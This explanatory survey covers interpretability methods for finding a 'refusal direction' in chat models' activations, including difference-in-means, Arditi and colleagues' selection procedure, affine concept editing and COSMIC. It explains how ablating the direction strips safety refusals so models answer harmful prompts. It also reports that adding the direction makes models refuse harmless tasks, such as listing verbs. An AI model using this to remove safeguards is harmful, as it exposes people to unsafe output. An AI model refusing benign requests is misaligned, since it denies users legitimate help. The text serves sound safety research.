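# Finding refusal directions in language models: methods that specify refusal in advance and methods that do not

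## What does it mean to say that refusal is a direction inside a language model?

A refusal direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations. Changing the activations along it makes the model more or less likely to decline a request. Chat models are trained to answer ordinary requests and turn down harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that in 13 open chat models one direction could switch much of this behaviour on and off. Researchers have since proposed many ways to find such directions. Some methods specify refusal in advance, using a list of words that typically open a refusal, a second model that judges replies, or prompts that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. Others do without some or all of these aids.

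### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small feed-forward network works on each token separately. Both add their results to the list, so at any depth the list is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into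 a probability for every possible next token.

Whatever one layer writes stays in the stream for later layers to read unless some layer deletes it, so a change at one depth can alter the reply. The individual entries of the list have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So it makes little sense to ask which entry holds refusal. A direction, which may involve every entry at once, is a better candidate. But the additive design does not guarantee that concepts correspond to directions. The layers also contain non-linear steps, and a network could in principle represent a concept along a curve.

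Most work on refusal reads activations at one particular place because of how chat software prepares the model's input. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software wraps each message in control tokens that mark who is speaking, joins the messages into one sequence, and for many models adds a few tokens at the end to open the assistant's turn. Without these final tokens, a model may continue the user's message. The format varies, even between models built on the same base model.

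The template tokens after the user's instruction are a good place to study refusal. They come before the reply begins, and because attention only runs backwards, they can draw on the whole request, while a token in the middle of the request carries no information about the words after it. They are also the same in every prompt, so a difference between two prompts' activations at one of these tokens comes from the request rather than the token itself. Arditi and colleagues take their candidate directions only from these tokens. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state". That name is partly an assumption, since they acknowledge that signals related to harm may already be present at the last token of the user's text.

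### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea behind refusal directions is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing an activation h as a sum c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. If this is right, the activation for a harmful chemistry question written in French would contain a vector for French, one for chemistry and one for harm, and a researcher could change one without changing the others.

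In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and several models represent the numbers they add on a spiral. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that every claim name a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of inputs.

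One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then fitted probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations. The probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at one layer. The choice also matters for refusal, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in the harm they ask for, in topic, in tone, and in whether the model refuses them, and a direction that separates the two groups might track any of these. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and that it could stand for something like harm or danger.

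### Directions, differences and two interventions

The projection of an activation x on a direction measures how far x extends along it. It is the dot product x·r̂, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of x and the unit vector r̂ (the direction scaled to length 1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, regardless of length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 is a considerable overlap, even though the angle is 60 degrees.

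Researchers usually obtain a direction by computing a difference in means. They start with a contrast set, which is two groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. They then average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (4, 3) on harmful prompts and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference in means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the harmful mean onto r̂ is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and that of the harmless mean is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

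Directional ablation removes from an activation its component along the direction:

x′ = x − (x·r̂) r̂

For the harmful mean, this gives (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84). The harmless mean moves to the same point because the two means differed only along r. The means therefore no longer distinguish the groups, although individual prompts within each group still differ in the other dimension. Activation addition instead adds the direction to an activation. Adding it to the harmless mean gives (1, −1) + (3, 4) = (4, 3), which is the original harmful mean.

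Using the mean has a mathematical justification. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, one with the target behaviour and one without, and look for the single vector that brings the activations without the behaviour closest to their partners when added to each of them. The vector that minimises the average squared distance is always the mean of the differences. A popular alternative is the first principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most. This axis can be far from the best vector, and if every pair differed by the same vector, the differences would not vary and the component would be undefined. In a multiple-choice test of refusal on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference reached 90% accuracy, a classifier's direction 80%, and two versions of the principal-component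 method 64% and 66%.

However, the theorem concerns distances between activations and does not directly describe behaviour. Success on multiple-choice questions also does not always carry over to written replies. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a vector built from multiple-choice answers changed refusal in that format but not in longer text.

### What the interventions test

Researchers can test whether a direction is sufficient for refusal by adding it while the model processes a harmless request it would normally answer, then checking whether the model refuses. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, Gemma 7B was asked for three benefits of yoga and, with the direction added, declined because it said yoga could be dangerous. To test whether the direction is necessary, researchers ablate it and check whether the model still refuses requests it would normally refuse.

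Ablation gives only limited evidence that a direction is necessary for refusal. Removing the direction might stop refusal by damaging something more general, since a model that produces nonsense has also stopped refusing. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) therefore count an intervention as successful only when the reply changes in the intended way and stays coherent. In one of their two models, replies began to lose coherence when they ablated three or more directions together. If ablation fails to stop refusal, the direction may still contribute to it, because the model may have another way of producing the same behaviour. Joad and colleagues therefore present both interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, and do not claim that it causally mediates refusal.

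### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

Both tests measure how often the model refuses. The usual measure for ablation is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers, which papers often call the attack success rate. For addition, it is the induced refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model now refuses. The related term over-refusal means any refusal of a request that the model should have answered. The accuracy of these figures depends on the method used to label the replies. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three automatic methods: a search for set phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, and a general language model prompted to act as judge.

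Phrase matching takes the least compute of the ways to identify refusals. Arditi and colleagues label a reply a refusal if any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", occurs anywhere in it. They also show that this method can mislabel replies. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, a modified model said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. The reply counted as a non-refusal because it contained no listed phrase, yet it gave the user nothing harmful. Another reply opened with a disclaimer and then supplied what the user had asked for, but phrase matching labeled it a refusal. They therefore add a separate score from Llama Guard 2, which classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

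How often phrase lists fail depends on how the models' replies are worded. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those in indirect language. Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching did much better, agreeing with human raters on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier. Their figures exclude replies on which the raters disagreed, which makes the task easier. On all 450 replies, WildGuard's agreement with the majority of raters drops to 89.5%.

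A model that judges replies can also label them refusals when they are not. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human raters reviewed 500 replies that a small judge model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, had labelled refusals, and found a substantive answer in 136 of them. A better judge, a fine-tuned model in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, agreed with the human labels on 90.0% of replies, about as closely as the human raters agreed with one another.

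Human raters also have trouble with partial refusals. The two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on 97% of refusals but on only 49% of partial refusals. The raters in the WildGuard comparison disagreed on about 11% of replies, typically ones that asked for clarification, or that stated a limitation and then offered some help. Much of this disagreement depends on how refusal is defined. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) label a reply only by the help it provides, since a model may say it is refusing and then comply, or the reverse. Two coders sorted replies into full, partial and non-compliance, and agreed on all 100 in a validation set. Both coders had co-written the paper and refined the categories over several pilot rounds, so outsiders would probably agree less. An ablation study that relies on a phrase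 list alone therefore risks counting a reworded refusal as compliance.

### Reading, controlling and being the only one

"Refusal is a direction" can mean that the direction can be used to detect refusal, that it can be used to control refusal, or that it is the only direction that controls refusal. The evidence for each claim is different.

A probe shows that a direction can be read if it separates refused from answered prompts along that direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a feature being present in an activation and later layers relying on it, and a probe can show only that the feature is present. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable signal may be a by-product with no causal link to the output.

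Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answers a medical question correctly in most attempts but gets it wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A probe could tell these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, but 29 variants of steering, tried on 1,273 questions, left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. Steering refusal with the same code worked, so a programming fault is unlikely. Liu's explanation is that removing the failure vector would also disturb a general direction between right and wrong answers, because about 88% of the vector coincided with that direction. The refusal vector had almost no such overlap. However, the probe was weak, since always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, and this may partly explain why steering failed.

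Even when a property can be both read and controlled, the best layer for each may differ. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of models that handle several kinds of input besides text, found that the best layer for probing tends to be later than the best layer for steering. By the layer where a property is easiest to read, the model's next word may already be largely determined. A researcher who picks a layer by probe accuracy could therefore pick a poor one for changing behaviour.

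Controlling refusal with a direction does not show that the direction is unique. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers refuse whenever the projection on (0.6, 0.8) is high enough. Pushing the harmless mean along the horizontal axis (1, 0) raises that projection by 0.6 per unit, so a push of about 8.3 units lifts it from −0.2 to 4.8, the value for the harmful mean. The model would then refuse, and the horizontal axis would pass the test of sufficiency even though refusal depends on the projection on (0.6, 0.8). Any direction that is not perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8) will do the same if the push is large enough and the model stays coherent.

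Wang and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models they tested, and that several distinct directions worked about equally well. These directions might be overlapping views of one mechanism or separate routes to the same behaviour. Researchers studying concept cones, regions in which every direction controls refusal, try to determine which.

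## How is a refusal direction found when the signs of refusal are specified in advance?

A difference in means takes little work once a researcher has two groups of prompts and knows where in the model to read their activations. But the same prompts give a different direction at every layer and token position, and only some of these directions control refusal. To build the contrast set and pick a direction, most methods rely on outside information about what refusal looks like. It can take several forms:

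- labelled prompts, which people have sorted into harmful and harmless requests, or into requests the model refused and requests it answered
- a list of refusal words, meaning the tokens or phrases with which a model usually declines
- an output judge, a second model that reads each reply and decides whether it is a refusal
- a written description of the behaviour, from which a language model can write test questions or score replies
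- a person's choice, for example of the layer, after reading sample replies

Most studies sort prompts by whether they are harmful, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts them by whether the model refused. It then subtracts the average activation on prompts the model did not refuse from the average on prompts it did. The two ways of sorting produce the same groups if the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one.

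### Two earlier contrastive methods

*Representation Engineering* (2023) paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and took the first principal component of the differences. In the chat model Vicuna-13B, this direction distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed that high when extra text in the prompt led the model to answer harmful instructions, so the direction tracked harmfulness and not the decision to refuse. Adding the direction still made the model more cautious, and the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 94% to 86%.

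In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built pairs of prompts that differ by a single token. They made two copies of each question with two possible answers, A and B, ending one copy with the letter of the refusing answer and the other with the letter of the other answer. They then averaged the difference in activations at that letter over many questions written by GPT-4.

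In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding this vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. The vector had almost no effect on refusal in free text from the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated how much refusal the replies showed on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average was 4.62 without the vector, 4.62 after adding it, and 4.60 after subtracting it. The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain this result, because a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), built in the same way, raised the corrigibility rating from 2.82 to 4.70.

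### Extracting the candidates

Arditi and colleagues take their activations from plain requests instead of multiple-choice answers. They draw 128 harmful training prompts from three public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of instructions for everyday tasks such as writing a speech or rephrasing a sentence. They use another 32 prompts of each kind as a validation set to compare candidate directions. The method uses only the prompts, so no one has to write or collect example replies.

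Each candidate direction is the model's mean activation on harmful prompts minus its mean activation on harmless prompts, taken at one layer and one template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates.

Ablating different candidates can have very different effects. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of ablating three of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the candidate chosen by the selection procedure cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 99% to 2% and barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (from 68.5 to 68.0). When a candidate from layer 12 was ablated instead, the model still refused every prompt. With one from layer 3, it refused 55% of them, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 52.4 to 32.8. All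 three vectors came from the same prompts by the same subtraction, so the selection step accounts for much of the method's success.

### Estimating refusal from the first token

Comparing candidates requires knowing how often the model refuses under each one, but generating full replies for every candidate and every validation prompt would take a lot of computing time. Arditi and colleagues observed that each model opens its refusals with only a few phrases, so as a shortcut they write down a set R of refusal tokens for each model family. For Gemma, Yi, Llama-2 and Llama-3, the set contains only "I", as in "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". For Qwen, it also contains "As", as in "As an AI".

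The model processes the prompt once and assigns a probability p to every token that could begin the reply. The refusal metric is computed from the total probability of the tokens in R:

P = sum of p over the tokens in R

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is 0.5, about 2.9 when P is 0.95, and about −4.6 when P is 0.01. Taking the logarithm of the odds spreads out probabilities near 0 or near 1 that would otherwise be hard to tell apart. The researchers use this token list to choose a direction, then test that direction by searching complete replies for a separate list of twelve phrases.

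The token list also affects which prompts the method uses. The method drops harmful validation and test prompts with a metric below 0, and harmless ones with a metric above 0. This leaves harmful prompts that the model probably refuses and harmless prompts that it probably answers.

### Choosing one candidate by three scores

Each candidate receives three scores on the validation prompts. The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts while the candidate is ablated, so a low value means ablation removes refusal. The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless prompts after activation addition, so a high value means adding the candidate produces refusal.

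The remaining score measures the side effects of ablation using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the probability of a token before ablation and q its probability afterwards, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens. It is 0 when nothing has changed. Suppose a model chooses between two opening words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.04 if ablation changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and about 0.12 if it changes them to 0.7 and 0.3. Arditi and colleagues compute the divergence for the first token of the reply and average it over the harmless validation prompts.

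The winner is the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that meet three conditions:

- the induce score is above 0
- the KL divergence is below 0.1
- the candidate comes from the first 80% of the layers

The limit on layers is meant to exclude some directions near the end of the network that do little more than raise the probability of a particular word. Ablating the direction for "I", for example, would lower the refusal metric only by stopping the model from writing "I". To check that their intervention on Llama-3 8B did not work this way, the researchers asked the modified model to repeat a stock refusal sentence, and it did.

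The selected directions come from quite different places, as these six of the 13 models show:

| Model | Token position, counted from the end | Layer | Bypass score | Induce score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 1 | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Yi 34B | 1 | 37 of 60 | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 14 of 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1 | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
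| Llama-3 8B | 5 | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 5 | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction comes from the last token before the reply. Its layer ranges from about a quarter of the way through the network, in Llama-2 70B, to just below the 80% limit, in Qwen 72B. Some directions only narrowly meet the selection criteria. The induce score of Llama-3 70B corresponds to a probability of about 53% that a reply to a harmless prompt opens with "I", and the KL divergence of Gemma 7B is close to the limit.

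The theory does not determine these thresholds. Wang and colleagues, who apply the procedure to 14 languages, allow a KL divergence of up to 0.2. Arditi and colleagues say that their method relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best one. They present their work as proof that such a direction exists and leave it to others to find the best way to extract it.

### Results on 13 models

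The 13 models belong to five families and range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To test whether the selected direction is necessary for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ablated it at every layer and token position while each model answered 100 harmful prompts from a public benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the prompts. Ablation reduced refusals and led to replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two shares differ after ablation largely because some replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content.

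To test whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers added it only at the layer it came from while the models responded to 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The models began to refuse these prompts. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list verbs in the present continuous, saying that this would be illegal and unethical.

Removing the refusal direction changed the models' scores on most general benchmarks by no more than about a point. The main exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 48.1 to 41.8. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so a model that refuses less often might well answer them differently.

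The effect of ablation also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. On a different benchmark, the ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful prompts without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one. Qwen 7B complied with 75.5% even with the Llama-2 system prompt. Explicit instructions can therefore produce refusal in Llama-2 after the direction is removed, which counts against the claim that the direction is necessary in every context.

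Ablating the direction changed the model's behavior on harmless prompts less than subtracting it did. Both methods reduced refusals in Llama-3 8B to 1%, but subtraction raised the model's prediction error on its own earlier replies to harmless prompts from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213. Activations on harmless prompts already have low values along the direction, and subtraction pushes them below their usual range. Ablation instead sets every activation's value along the direction to zero.

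### Resetting the component to its harmless average

Ablation sets an activation's projection onto the direction to 0. This is not necessarily a sensible value, because nothing in a network's design guarantees that a projection of 0 corresponds to "no refusal". For example, if harmless prompts have an average projection of 10 and harmful prompts an average of 15, ablation sets both to 0, which moves the harmful prompts from 5 above the original harmless average to 10 below it.

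Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose a correction that they call affine concept editing (ACE). A linear function of an activation has no constant term, whereas an affine function may have one. In their account, the degree of refusal is an affine function, and its zero point is the average harmless activation. Their edit removes the component along the direction and puts back the component that the harmless mean h has:

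x′ = x − (x·r̂) r̂ + (h·r̂) r̂

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the harmful mean was (4, 3), the harmless mean was (1, −1), and the unit direction was (0.6, 0.8). Plain ablation moved the harmful mean to (1.12, −0.84). The harmless mean's projection onto the unit direction is −0.2, so ACE adds −0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, −0.16) to the ablated point. The result is (1, −1), which is the harmless mean.

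A further term, αr, sets the amount of refusal. At α = 0 the edited activations have the average harmless value along the direction, and at α = 1 they have the average harmful value. Ordinary activation addition adds the same amount to every prompt's activations, so prompts that start with higher values along the direction also end with higher values. ACE sets all prompts to the same value along the direction, so α should determine whether the model refuses, regardless of the prompt.

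Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models and found that α controlled refusal more consistently than ordinary addition did, though not perfectly. Llama 3 8B refused harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate only when α was set slightly outside its intended range, at −0.5 or 1.5. They suggest that the direction may be imprecise, or that ablation may not erase all the information about refusal.

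The clearest case for the correction is Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. Plain ablation made this model produce strings of random characters, while ACE produced coherent text. This is only one model of an unusual type, and plain ablation worked on all the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tried. Still, the result shows that ablation can fail because of a poor choice of zero point, so a failure does not by itself mean that the direction is wrong.

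ACE changes how a researcher applies a direction, which could come from any method. Instead of a list of refusal words, Marshall and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, prompted with five worked examples, to judge whether each reply was a refusal. They took activations only from the last token before the reply and chose a layer near the middle of the network by inspecting the results. Poor choices either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

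In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) object that such a procedure takes a lot of work, is hard to reproduce, and ignores earlier token positions. The objection has some merit for Llama 3 8B, where Marshall and colleagues used layer 15 and the last token, while the automatic search by Arditi and colleagues had chosen layer 12 and the fifth token from the end.

### Where lists of refusal words fail

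A metric that reads only the first token of a reply can misclassify it. If "I" is on the list of refusal tokens, a reply that begins "I can do that!" counts towards refusal, while one that begins "Here's why I cannot help" does not. Siu and colleagues give both examples in arguing for COSMIC, which selects a direction without reading the model's output.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. Arditi and colleagues reported a flat-Earth reply from a modified Llama-3 70B that began with "I'm happy to help!". Its first token, "I", is the only token on the refusal list for Llama-3. A direction that makes a model answer this way could therefore receive a poor bypass score and be rejected in favor of a less effective one.

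How well refusal words work for selecting a direction depends on the model. For Gemma 2B, the metric based on these words separated harmful from harmless prompts well, because the model usually began with "I" only when it was about to refuse. For the later Gemma-2-27B, Siu and colleagues report that selection by refusal words did not converge on a direction. The word list may not be the only cause, since this model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts were unusually similar, which would make a good direction hard to extract by any method.

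Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the probability of their first token may indicate little about whether they will refuse. Searching the whole reply for set phrases can also miss many refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled 50 replies from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model by hand. A phrase list identified only 36% of the refusals, though it never mistook an answer for a refusal. A Llama Guard model identified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the answers. The difference is large, but the sample is small, and the percentages imply that it included 25 refusals.

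A safety classifier can replace phrase matching only for harmful prompts. A reply to a harmless prompt is normally safe whether the model answers or declines, so the classifier cannot distinguish answers from refusals. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) therefore uses Llama Guard 2 for harmful prompts and phrase matching for harmless ones. It still selects its direction with the refusal-token procedure that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024.

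The list of tokens that signal refusal must be adapted to each language. Wang and colleagues gave each model harmful and harmless prompts in each language, and collected the opening tokens that were both frequent in and distinctive of replies to the harmful prompts. German refusals typically began with "Ich" and Chinese ones with "我", both meaning "I", while Japanese refusals often began with the apology "申し訳". The lists also varied between models in the same language. For Korean, the lists for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B had to include the first syllable of an apology, while the list for Llama-3.1-8B had to include a humble word for "I".

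With this procedure, researchers don't have to guess the words, but the model must already refuse in the language concerned. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, which left few refusals to build a list from. The only token the procedure found for Yoruba was the English word "I".

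## How does COSMIC choose a refusal direction without reading the model's output?

COSMIC (Cosine Similarity Metrics for Inversion of Concepts) chooses among candidate directions by comparing the model's activations instead of looking for refusals in its replies. Siu and colleagues reason that adding a good refusal direction should make the activations for a harmless prompt resemble those for a harmful one, and that ablating it should make the activations for a harmful prompt resemble those for a harmless one. In principle, one therefore doesn't need to know how a model words its refusals in each language.

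COSMIC changes only the selection step. The candidates are still differences in means, and a researcher can apply the chosen direction either by plain ablation and addition or by affine concept editing (ACE), which resets the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts. COSMIC scores the candidates under whichever intervention the researcher plans to use, so it can choose a different direction for each.

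### Candidates and evaluation layers

Siu and colleagues use 180 harmful and 180 harmless prompts to extract candidate directions, and 100 of each to compare them. They extract one candidate from the input to each layer at each of the last five template tokens, so Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, has 400 candidates.

COSMIC then chooses the layers at which to measure each candidate direction's effect. At every layer, it computes the cosine similarity between activations on harmful and harmless training prompts, and it keeps the 10% of layers with the lowest similarity. This is about three layers in a 32-layer model and eight in an 80-layer one.

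Siu and colleagues expect these layers to encode refusal most strongly and to come after the model forms the concept of refusal. Their position matters because adding a vector at one layer affects only that layer and later ones, so an evaluation layer before the addition would show no change.

But harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and tone, so the layers where they differ most may not be the ones that matter for refusal. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% rule is a heuristic that may not suit every model. They did not investigate which layers directly cause the model to refuse.

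### The score

COSMIC runs the model on the validation prompts and averages the activations for the first token of the reply, in each evaluation layer, under four conditions:

- a: harmless prompts with no intervention
- a₊: harmless prompts with the candidate added
- b: harmful prompts with no intervention
- b₋: harmful prompts with the candidate ablated

For each condition, it joins the averages from all the evaluation layers into one long list of numbers. The score is then

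score = cos(a₊, b) + cos(b₋, a)

The cosine of a₊ and b is high when addition makes harmless prompts look harmful, and the cosine of b₋ and a is high when ablation makes harmful prompts look harmless. The highest possible score is 2. COSMIC picks the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass three filters.

The two-dimensional example from the earlier sections shows how the score works. The harmless mean was (1, −1) and the harmful mean was (4, 3). Suppose that COSMIC measures the effect of two candidates, (3, 4) and (3, 0), on these means at a single layer:

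| Candidate | Harmless mean after addition | Cosine with harmful mean | Harmful mean after ablation | Cosine with harmless mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 1.000 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0.990 | 1.990 |
| (3, 0) | (4, −1) | 0.631 | (0, 3) | −0.707 | −0.076 |

COSMIC chooses the candidate (3, 4) by a wide margin. Ablating (3, 0) leaves the harmful mean pointing 135 degrees away from the harmless mean, because the two means also differ along the vertical axis.

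The cosine must be 1.000 here because (3, 4) is the difference between these two means. If COSMIC measured each candidate at the layer and token it came from, every candidate would get 1.000 for addition. COSMIC instead measures the effect in the chosen evaluation layers, usually after other layers have processed the changed activations. A candidate scores well only if its effect persists through those layers and resembles the effect of a real harmful or harmless prompt.

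Siu and colleagues prefer cosine similarity to distance because distance penalises a change for being too strong. Adding twice the vector (3, 4) to the harmless mean gives (7, 7), which is 5 units from the harmful mean, the same distance as before the change. Measured by distance, the intervention has made no progress, even though the result's cosine similarity with the harmful mean is 0.990, close to the maximum of 1.

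COSMIC probably saves little computing time compared with the refusal-word procedure, which also needs only the start of a reply. Both methods run the model on many prompts for every candidate direction. With 400 candidates and 200 validation prompts, COSMIC needs at least 80,000 runs for Llama-3.1-70B. It does save researchers the work of compiling a word list or, as Marshall and colleagues did, inspecting results by hand to choose a layer.

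### Three filters against false positives

Some candidates change the activations in the evaluation layers as intended but do not change whether the model refuses. Siu and colleagues saw signs of this in Llama-3.1-70B when they applied candidates with ACE. The similarity peaked between layers 25 and 35 for the four earlier template tokens, but for the last template token it rose sharply again after layer 35.

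According to the COSMIC paper, the last template token comes immediately before the reply, so changing it has an unusually strong effect on the activations for the reply's first token, where COSMIC takes its measurements. A change in a late layer can make these activations look right without affecting the earlier layers where the model forms the concept of refusal.

One filter therefore removes last-token candidates from late layers. For each of the other four tokens, COSMIC finds the layer with the highest similarity, then takes the median of those four layers. It does this separately for ablation and addition, and drops any last-token candidate from a layer later than both medians. For example, if the best layers under ablation are 26, 28, 30 and 34, their median is 29. If the median under addition is 31, COSMIC drops last-token candidates from layer 32 onwards.

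This filter could also remove directions that work. When Siu and colleagues used refusal words to select a direction for ACE in Llama-3.1-70B, the selected direction came from the last token at layer 41, well beyond the layers where the other tokens peaked.

The other two filters use the same limits as Arditi and colleagues. COSMIC discards candidates from the last 20% of layers and candidates with a KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless prompts.

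There is good evidence that the KL limit reduces side effects. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) tested five steering methods with and without the same limit. Without it, the interventions removed refusal more effectively, but unintended changes in other behaviours often more than doubled.

COSMIC does use the model's output in its KL filter, which compares the probabilities of output tokens before and after ablation. The filter does not check those tokens for refusals. Siu and colleagues describe the method as "entirely independent of model outputs", but it would be more accurate to say that it needs no information about what a refusal looks like in text.

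### Results on eight models

Siu and colleagues compared COSMIC with selection by refusal words on eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Under plain ablation and addition, the two methods chose these directions, with the token position counted from the end of the prompt:

| Model | Refusal words: token, layer | COSMIC: token, layer |
|---|---|---|
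| Llama-3.1-70B | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 11 | 5, 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5, 12 | 1, 11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3, 50 | 3, 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, 15 | 1, 15 |
| Gemma-2-27B | none found | 4, 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1, 23 | 2, 23 |
| Gemma-7B | 1, 14 | 4, 14 |

In the seven models where both methods found a direction, the layers they chose never differed by more than one. This is the best evidence for COSMIC, because it compares activations, while the other method uses the probability of words such as "I". But both start from the same kind of candidates and share two filters, which makes some agreement more likely. The choices were further apart with ACE: in Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the refusal-word method chose layer 41 and COSMIC chose layer 32.

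Siu and colleagues tested the directions on 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to evaluate the replies to harmful prompts. They describe COSMIC's results as generally competitive with those of the older methods, and occasionally worse.

How a direction was applied often affected the results greatly. With directions chosen by COSMIC, Gemma-2-9B complied with 47% of harmful prompts under plain ablation and 78% under ACE, but Qwen2.5-72B complied with 88% under plain ablation and 57% under ACE.

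The largest models were also harder to push towards refusal. When the direction was added, Llama-3.1-70B refused 70% of harmless prompts with the plain method and 30% with ACE, while Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% or more with either. Siu and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes may represent refusal differently.

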